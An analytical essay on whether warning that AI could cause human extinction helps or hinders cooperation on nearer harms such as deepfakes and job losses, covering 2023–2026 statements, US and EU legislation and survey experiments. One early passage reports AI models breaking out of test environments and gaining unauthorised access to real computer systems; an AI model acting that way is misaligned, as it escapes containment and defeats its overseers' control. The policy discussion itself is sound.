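# Does framing AI as an extinction risk help or hinder cooperation on nearer harms?

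## The two kinds of AI risk and the dispute over which to stress

People worry about two kinds of risk from artificial intelligence (AI). One is that an attack, an accident or a machine beyond human control could cause a catastrophe and, at worst, end humanity. The other is harm that is already happening or expected soon, such as fabricated videos of politicians and the loss of jobs to software. A person can worry about both, but campaigners, scientists and governments have to choose which to stress, and they have argued loudly over that choice since 2023.

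Some people warn in public that AI could kill everyone. Critics answer that these warnings draw attention and political effort away from people AI is already hurting. Others, more hopeful, argue that governments that fear the same catastrophe will start talking to each other, and that these talks will make the nearer problems easier to settle too. The disagreement matters most for cooperation between states, because dangerous AI systems and fake videos both cross borders. It also affects whether groups within a country, such as trade unions and AI safety campaigners, push for rules together or get in each other's way.

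### Catastrophic risk and nearer harms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a vast scale, including human extinction. Discussion centres on two routes to it, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use AI to cause the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, describes systems that can supply information about biological and chemical weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. The experts found it hard to assess how far practical obstacles would still stop that novice.

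Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The same experts judged in February 2026 that existing systems were not capable of this. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Associated Press). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. The episodes fell well short of a permanent escape, but they make the February judgement look less certain.

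Nearer harms are harms from AI that are happening now or expected soon. Two of the most discussed are misinformation and damage to workers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives an Irish example of misinformation. Before the 2025 presidential election, a deepfake (a realistic video made with AI) spread on social media with the false news that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It came down after people reported it.

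The evidence for the labour example in the same work is less clear. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. In the same industries, employment among people in their fifties rose. AI replacing beginners would produce that pattern, but changes in how firms hire also played a part, and the bank's researchers could not isolate AI's share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence of no effect on overall employment and some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

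So the contrast between proven present harms and speculative future ones is too simple. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that problems such as bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may do serious damage within a decade. "Nearer" describes only when a harm starts, not how long it lasts or how much it matters.

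### How the dispute began

Researchers had disagreed for years about which risks to stress, and in 2023 the dispute reached the newspapers. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that the letter drew fierce criticism from other researchers who were also trying to limit AI's damage to society. These critics thought it dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harms that the industry was already causing.

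The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers at Chinese universities also signed, as did the chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. A short preamble explains that the statement was kept brief because experts found it difficult to speak about the most severe risks. A single sentence would create "common knowledge" by letting each worried expert see how many others were worried too.

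The statement did not explicitly set extinction against nearer harms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation among the immediate risks and asked governments to address the threat to human existence as well. But the statement was a single sentence that emphasised extinction, and critics responded to that emphasis. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied the same day that a global priority ought to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, which the critics considered more likely, then harms that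 people could reduce today should come first.

In June, an editorial in the journal *Nature* made a similar argument, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called the warnings fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

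In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered the editorial by arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compared AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or something like one accident in ten million flights. He offered that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the species, and the probabilities of disaster that AI experts put forward are far higher. Price saw no reason why people should not care about both kinds of risk. However, he and the editors were partly addressing different questions. His principle explains why the danger deserves attention, but it does not cover how that attention affects other issues, which was half of *Nature*'s complaint.

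Public argument flared up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Critics restated the objection from 2023 just as quickly, among them Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, and Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

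### Framing, crowding out and spillover

Extinction framing means presenting AI mainly as a threat to humanity's survival, whether in speeches, campaigns, reports or negotiations. A minister who mentions extinction once in an hour-long speech about jobs and schools is not using this framing.

Crowding out happens when one issue takes attention, money, time or political support that another would otherwise have had. Spillover happens when cooperation on one issue makes cooperation on another more likely or deeper. Extinction framing could therefore hurt cooperation on nearer harms through crowding out, help it through spillover, or leave it roughly unchanged. The last possibility is quite plausible, though it gets little notice because nobody campaigns for it. Governments that were never going to agree on misinformation may go on disagreeing whether or not AI is framed as an extinction risk.

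All three answers compare what happened with what would have happened if the same people had talked about AI differently. The events of September 2026 show how easy it is to go wrong without that comparison. Fear of AI escaping control surged at the same time as a backlash over data centres, electricity bills and jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the backlash had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections. That the two rose together doesn't show that talk of extinction does no damage to concern about jobs, because a common cause could have lifted both, and concern about jobs might have risen further without the competition. Polls that Lichtenberg cites also show American opinion turning against data centres in February and March, half a year before Coxon's post, so the everyday grievances may have prepared an audience for the extinction warning rather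 than the reverse.

Whether extinction framing helps or hinders also depends on what it is compared with, which people in this debate often don't specify. A campaign about extinction might do more for rules on deepfakes than no campaign about AI would, but less than a campaign about deepfakes. If so, both sides could cite the same facts to support their view.

The answer may also depend on the audience. Members of the public can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, or at least can easily tell a pollster they have. Legislatures have less room to add concerns because committee hours are limited and one bill can delay another. But a dramatic warning can also break a legislative deadlock. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with uniting three senators, whose views on AI had been far apart, behind a single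 bill. States bargain with rivals and must worry about what those rivals will do with any concession, so a finding about voters is weak evidence about diplomats.

Whether AI poses an extinction risk is a separate question from whether saying so helps or hinders cooperation on nearer harms. Even a true warning can crowd out other work. A town that rightly prepares for a flood, for example, may put off repairing its school. Cooperation prompted by a false warning can also spill over to real problems, as when two governments set up a hotline against a danger that never existed and later find it useful in a real crisis. A warning's popularity doesn't show whether it is true. Lichtenberg points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim, whether true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it.

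In practice people conflate the two questions. Bristow and colleagues suggest this is because how likely someone thinks uncontrollable AI is shapes their view of how to divide money and effort, and even of whether the two causes compete for the same resources. The size of the risk matters at a later step, when one has to decide whether a given amount of crowding out is acceptable.

### The premises of the spillover argument

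Those who think that talk of extinction crowds out nearer harms rest their case on premises about scarce attention and on who gains from the warnings. The hopeful case has a different structure. It is a chain with three links:

1. Fear of an AI catastrophe brings states together.
2. Cooperation that starts this way carries over to other issues.
3. The nearer harms are the kind of issue it carries over to.

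The argument depends on all three premises. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about one in three. Spillover might happen in some other way, but then fear of extinction would not be the cause.

The Center for AI Safety offers a precedent for the claim that fear unites states. Hendrycks said in 2023 that the world has cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI calls for the same level of effort. In September 2026 a former British Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place. These are appeals, not agreements. The Chinese and Russian signatories of the 2023 statement signed as individuals and cannot commit their governments. Fear of a rival also works against cooperation,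 because a government that believes superintelligence is dangerous can conclude that it should build it first. Huamani notes that the American companies are trying to outpace Chinese developers, in a race that the Trump administration is keen to win.

Cooperation might carry over from one kind of AI risk to the other in several ways. Officials who have negotiated once know whom to contact the next time. An organisation with staff and a budget can take on new tasks. Governments can also practise issue linkage, negotiating or enforcing two or more issues together so that the outcome on one depends on the others. But carry-over is not guaranteed, because states can just as well create a body for one specific danger and never expand its remit.

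The premise about the nearer harms depends on what the two kinds of risk have in common. The World Internet Conference wants countries to share safety tests, checks on whether developers keep their promises, and reports of AI incidents, for risks ranging from fraud to catastrophe. An office that receives reports of runaway systems could presumably also receive reports of election deepfakes. But fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries the conference assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Job losses fit the scheme less well, because testing a model before release will not show how many fewer junior clerks its buyers will hire. The conference recommends such testing for dangers that would be hard to reverse, and long-term monitoring for effects that build up slowly, such as changes in employment.

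Several writers also connect the two kinds of risk in the opposite direction, from present harms to future ones. In August 2023 Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that reduce existing risks and leave societies better prepared for new ones, and they doubted that anyone who neglected the present harms would manage the future ones. If they are right, the remedies overlap, which supports the premise. But the overlap gives no reason to think it is better to start with extinction than with present harms.

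The same chain can apply to groups inside a country, with campaigners in place of states. Sanders, who has warned for years about what happens to workers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, both support a moratorium on building data centres. An essay from the LPE Project, a group that studies law and political economy, calls this a potential "alliance of convenience" and criticises it for accepting the industry's own story of imminent transformation. But the alliance has an obvious basis, since a halt to construction would slow down both a system that threatens humanity and one that replaces office staff. The two men would have much less common ground on a rule against deepfakes in elections.

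## The argument that talk of extinction crowds out nearer harms

The complaint about extinction framing usually comes in a sentence or two. While everyone discusses the end of the world, nobody fixes the software that rejects job applicants. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Talk of extinction draws attention, money and lawmakers' time.
2. All three are limited.
3. Much of what extinction draws would otherwise have gone to nearer harms.
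4. So nearer harms get less than they would have got if people had talked about AI differently.

Most critics leave out step 3, and the argument doesn't work without it. An editor who makes room for a piece on runaway AI may drop one on deepfakes, but she may instead drop one on football. Blake Richards and three co-authors, writing in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, came closest to supplying the missing step. They argued that public debate concentrates on a few topics because institutions have finite attention and people take cues from each other about what deserves it. This is plausible, but debate could also concentrate on AI as a whole, in which case a scare about extinction would bring more readers to the deepfake story too.

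Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from press articles. In their version, the first premise is that talk of extinction raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about systems that don't exist yet. A second premise links these effects to neglect of the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would divert anything from work on present harms.

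They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, someone worried about bias might spend money cleaning a model's training data, and someone worried about extinction might consider that money wasted. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the conclusion comes partly from one side of the dispute. Their three questions are still the right ones to ask about the evidence.

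### Who gains from the warnings

The critics' strongest argument in 2026 is more about who has power over the debate than how much coverage each harm gets. In his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He says politicians and journalists are poorly equipped to criticise what technologists tell them, so they assume that the people who build AI know best what it will do. When Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC interviewer that a chance of human extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", her only reply was "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wants people to dispute the framing rather than the probabilities. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which argues that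 the industry's boosters and its prophets of doom promote the same exaggerated picture of the technology.

If Ball and Bender are right, a count of newspaper articles would miss much of the damage. The number of stories about jobs could hold steady while reporters interviewed engineers and stopped calling trade unions. Nobody seems to have measured whether this shift has happened, so this version of the argument is neither confirmed nor refuted.

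Marcus thinks a decade of talk about doom has, on balance, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because each new warning persuades venture capitalists to invest billions more. He regards the resulting concentration of power as dangerous in itself. Richard Seymour makes a harsher accusation in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who warn that their products could wipe out humanity are telling the world that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Swoboda and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that politicians use distant dangers to draw attention away from their failures on present ones.

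The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answered these accusations in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, sorting them into three stories. In one, companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their product. In another, they want to keep newspapers off subjects such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies hope governments will trust only a few large firms with a dangerous technology. Alexander calls all three clearly false.

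His first reason is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Several insiders also gave up large sums of money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

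His second reason is that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017 an adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. According to the adviser, OpenAI's president kept asking how the company would raise more money. The president evidently didn't see the warning as a way to do that.

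Alexander's third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and Swoboda and colleagues explain why they might be. A company that frightens the public about future AI makes lawmakers more worried about AI in general, which invites regulation now. An industry trying to avoid regulation would probably play down the risks of its products, as tobacco and energy firms did.

All this counts heavily against the view that the fear is invented. It counts much less against Marcus's argument, because he accepts that at least some people in these companies really do believe AI could kill everyone, and he objects to the effects of their saying so. A sincere warning can still attract investors. It can also be convenient, since a company chooses which of its many sincere beliefs to publicise.

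Marcus's claim depends on warnings causing investment, and the timing isn't evidence that they do. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold after 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm more simply. Even if warnings were proven to cause investment, that wouldn't show that nearer harms lost attention. The investment might have made those harms worse, because richer companies build more data centres and replace more clerks, but that is a different objection from saying that talk of extinction distracts people from them.

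Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steered public discussion towards future risks, but that finding holds up poorly now. Their examples, both from 2024, were Google's apology for a biased image generator and complaints that OpenAI had stopped staff from reporting safety concerns to regulators. Two years later, Alexander himself describes company warnings as having reached a crescendo. Because the framing that critics complain of is now easy to find, their argument depends more on how that framing has affected institutions.

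### Attention and money

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald made the fullest attempt to measure whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to nearer harms. He compared search interest, social media followings, grants and policies before and after that spring's burst of publicity about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his figures. Grunewald works in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people who worry about extinction.

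He built a statistical model of Google searches that adjusted for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series typically varies), searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 0.44. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3, and those for Emily Bender rose by 0.4. The estimate for "algorithmic bias" was also positive, though its interval just included zero, and most of the other estimates were too close to zero to interpret. Well-known critics of the industry also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the scare as before it.

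The grants support the same conclusion. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, roughly four times as much per year. The foundation's grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the critic Timnit Gebru, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no deadline.

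Grunewald rightly called each strand of this evidence weak. His search model assumes that the hidden influences on each topic are unrelated, which can't be true of a spring when a new version of ChatGPT's underlying model raised interest in almost every topic. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so the August 2023 awards may reflect what their staff thought before the scare. Growth doesn't settle step 3 either, because work on nearer harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. His data do rule out a sudden collapse in attention or funding, though some critics in 2023 wrote as if one were under way.

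A count covering 2024 to 2026 would be much more useful, especially if it included the weeks after Coxon's resignation. On funding, Marcus roughly estimates that people who warn of doom have raised perhaps a billion dollars or more. The grants to the Algorithmic Justice League are tiny by comparison, but the gap shows only that one cause has richer supporters. Without that cause, a donor who funds extinction research because she fears extinction would more likely have funded pandemic prevention than audits of hiring software.

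### What lawmakers passed

Legislation makes a better test, because lawmakers' time is scarce. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and also addressed bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that same month that stressing hypothetical dangers over existing ones would shift "valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending both sets of protections.

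California's record in 2024 counts against the argument. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues report two of his objections, that the bill might burden the state's AI companies and that it did not cover smaller systems that could do as much damage.

The next year looks more like what the critics fear. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law for frontier models (the most advanced ones). It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss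 workers. In his veto message, however, he objected that the bill put requirements on businesses that used even innocuous tools. Much the same worry about cost had helped to defeat the catastrophic-risk bill the year before. Nothing in the message suggests that he thought workers could wait because extinction was more urgent.

Other legislatures have taken up both nearer harms and catastrophic risk. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and it passed a law on frontier AI the same year. In May 2025 Congress enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them. Its Senate sponsors, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, are now trying to write a bill on catastrophic AI risk together.

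Whether these efforts succeed seems to depend on how much they would cost businesses. Hardly anyone lobbies against laws on sexual deepfakes, so those laws pass easily. Rules on hiring and dismissal affect every large employer, which gives businesses more reason to oppose them. Both address nearer harms, so extinction framing could explain the difference only if it crowded out one and not the other.

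Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement with Lazar and Howard, has since said he was wrong that talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms. He distinguishes its effect on individual opinions from its effect on coalitions that influence policy, and no longer believes in either. Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on opinions and found no loss of concern about immediate harms. As for coalitions, Narayanan says that since the 2023 order, people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts despite being unwilling to work together.

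### Frontier rules in exchange for state laws

Concern about extinction is most likely to displace action on nearer harms through a bargain that has come up repeatedly in Washington. Congress would regulate the most advanced models and, in return, stop states from passing certain AI laws of their own (known as preemption). Since most regulation of nearer harms has come from the states, a bill meant to prevent catastrophe could remove protections against misinformation.

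In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Laws on the use or deployment of AI would survive, which appears to include bans on election deepfakes and rules about hiring software. But Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override two Californian measures on nearer harms. One is a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The other is part of a law on watermarks, the hidden marks that help people recognise AI-made content,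 and losing it would directly set back efforts against misinformation.

It is doubtful that extinction framing produced this bargain. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no rules for frontier models attached, and the Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. They therefore wanted to override the states even without talk of catastrophe. The sponsors' stated reasons are also commercial. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office cites avoiding a patchwork of state regulations and not undermining innovation. The draft also sets its threshold for catastrophe well short of extinction, at death or injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property damage.

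The groups most worried about catastrophe also opposed the trade. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed preemption and defended state laws on child safety and consumer protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group focused on AI safety, ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Labour groups, civil society groups and industry also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Industry's opposition makes it hard to see the draft as simply what companies asked for. The revenue threshold also fits badly with the claim of regulatory capture, since it exempts the small rivals that large firms supposedly want to hold back.

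Fear of catastrophe may still have made it easier to win support for preemption, a long-standing industry request. Almost no senator would vote for preemption alone in 2025, but a Democrat can defend it when it comes with rules against catastrophe.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan brought back a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which sets a national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. The sponsors narrowed the preemption, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Even after that endorsement, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that worries about frontier AI, continued to defend the states' powers, objecting to the remaining preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

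Narrowing the bill to catastrophe seems to have both helped and hurt efforts against nearer harms. The narrower bill threatened fewer state laws. But the June draft had also covered workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the new bill grew only out of the draft's commerce provisions. The provisions for workers apparently have to wait for another bill. This is probably the clearest example of crowding out in the American record, though a fairly mild one, because those provisions had not been close to passing.

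In the Senate, Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, have discussed a similar exchange. Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their bill would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. If that was his real reason, work on a nearer harm took time away from work on catastrophic risks.

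The unity that followed Coxon's resignation didn't last the month. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the senators still hadn't agreed on a bill. Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Other legislators kept working on both nearer harms and catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on a single day in October, one Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers and another published a framework for catastrophic risks.

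### The European delay

The European Union looks at first like a stronger case of crowding out. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts job applicants or assesses workers. An amendment postponed most of those duties, including protections for workers, from August 2026 to December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). It did not delay the EU AI Office's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes the largest systems and the ones people fear most.

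The rest of the amendment does not fit this pattern. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. Members of the European Parliament also voted to add a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendment thus kept or added protections against deception and fake images while delaying those for workers and other people subject to automated decisions. The rules for general-purpose models cover copyright as well as large-scale dangers. If extinction framing had pushed aside nearer harms as a class, the amendment would not have left the disclosure duties on schedule or added the nudifier ban.

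Supporters of the delay spoke of "simplification", "burden reduction" and protecting Europe's competitiveness, according to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026). In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had called in an open letter for a two-year pause on both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. They got most of the pause they wanted on the high-risk rules, but none on the general-purpose rules.

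The critics could be partly right about that split, since fear of the largest models may have helped protect the general-purpose rules from lobbying that the high-risk rules couldn't withstand. But practical differences between the rules could also explain it. The general-purpose duties had applied since August 2025, and only a few very large companies have to meet the most demanding of them. The high-risk rules would have reached thousands of firms at once, before the technical standards they needed were ready. Industry wanted to delay the high-risk rules anyway, so even on the critics' reading, fear of catastrophe protected the general-purpose rules without causing that delay.

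### Signs of alliance

Some campaigners now use the warnings in court. On 12 November 2026 a group of non-profits including Public Citizen, which has campaigned for American consumers for decades, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the leaders issued those warnings to keep regulators and consumer groups at bay, they have backfired. But the suit has only been filed so far, and a victory would stop new models without compensating anyone for the harm existing ones have done.

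In September, Sanders introduced the bill he had promised after Coxon's resignation, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Greg Casar, a House Democrat who came into politics through labour organising. Besides the pause and the ban, it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Two politicians known for defending workers have thus sponsored the most drastic remedy for extinction risk, though it is less certain that workers would gain. The new department could take up automation and pay. But a ban on superintelligence would not affect the software that already sorts job applications, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

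The American left is split over whether to warn of extinction. Within two days of each other in September, Seymour dismissed the fear of extinction as a fantasy that hides real damage, and Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and that private companies shouldn't hold such power over the future. People on either side could accept that argument. Readers of all three magazines would probably support much the same rules for AI companies, but they disagree about whether a campaign for those rules should begin with extinction.

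## What survey experiments show about public concern

Whether a campaign for AI rules should begin with extinction depends partly on how the warning affects people. Researchers can test this by showing the warning to a randomly chosen group, withholding it from everyone else, and then asking both groups the same questions. Because the groups are chosen at random, an outside event such as a new version of ChatGPT can't easily explain a difference between them, though it could explain a change in search figures.

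### The headline experiments of 2024

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses beforehand so they couldn't pick one later to suit the data.

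Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated various outcomes in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was how likely they thought the problem was to happen within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. Study 1 asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2 and used all three ratings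 in Study 3. Separating them is useful because someone could become surer that AI will produce fake election videos and yet care less about them.

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so even if the headlines had no effect, about three tests would produce p-values below 0.05 by chance. An adjusted p-value corrects for this by raising each p-value to allow for the number of tests. The simplest method multiplies it by that number, and other methods raise it by less.

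These are the effects of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale:

| What people rated | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
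| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. In Study 1, the capability rating for immediate harms rose instead, perhaps because any dramatic story about AI makes it seem more powerful. The rise in Study 3 was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after the adjustment.

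Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual cut-off, though 0.049 would hardly have been stronger evidence. A stronger reason for doubt is that when a larger sample answered the same question in Study 3, those who had read about extinction gave slightly higher ratings, a difference that could easily be chance. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for this difference, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a slight one.

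Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, however. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so a reaction confined to British readers would not have appeared in Study 3. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Chance still seems the more likely explanation, because the same readers in Study 2 also rated immediate harms as more probable, and that effect faded in Study 3 too.

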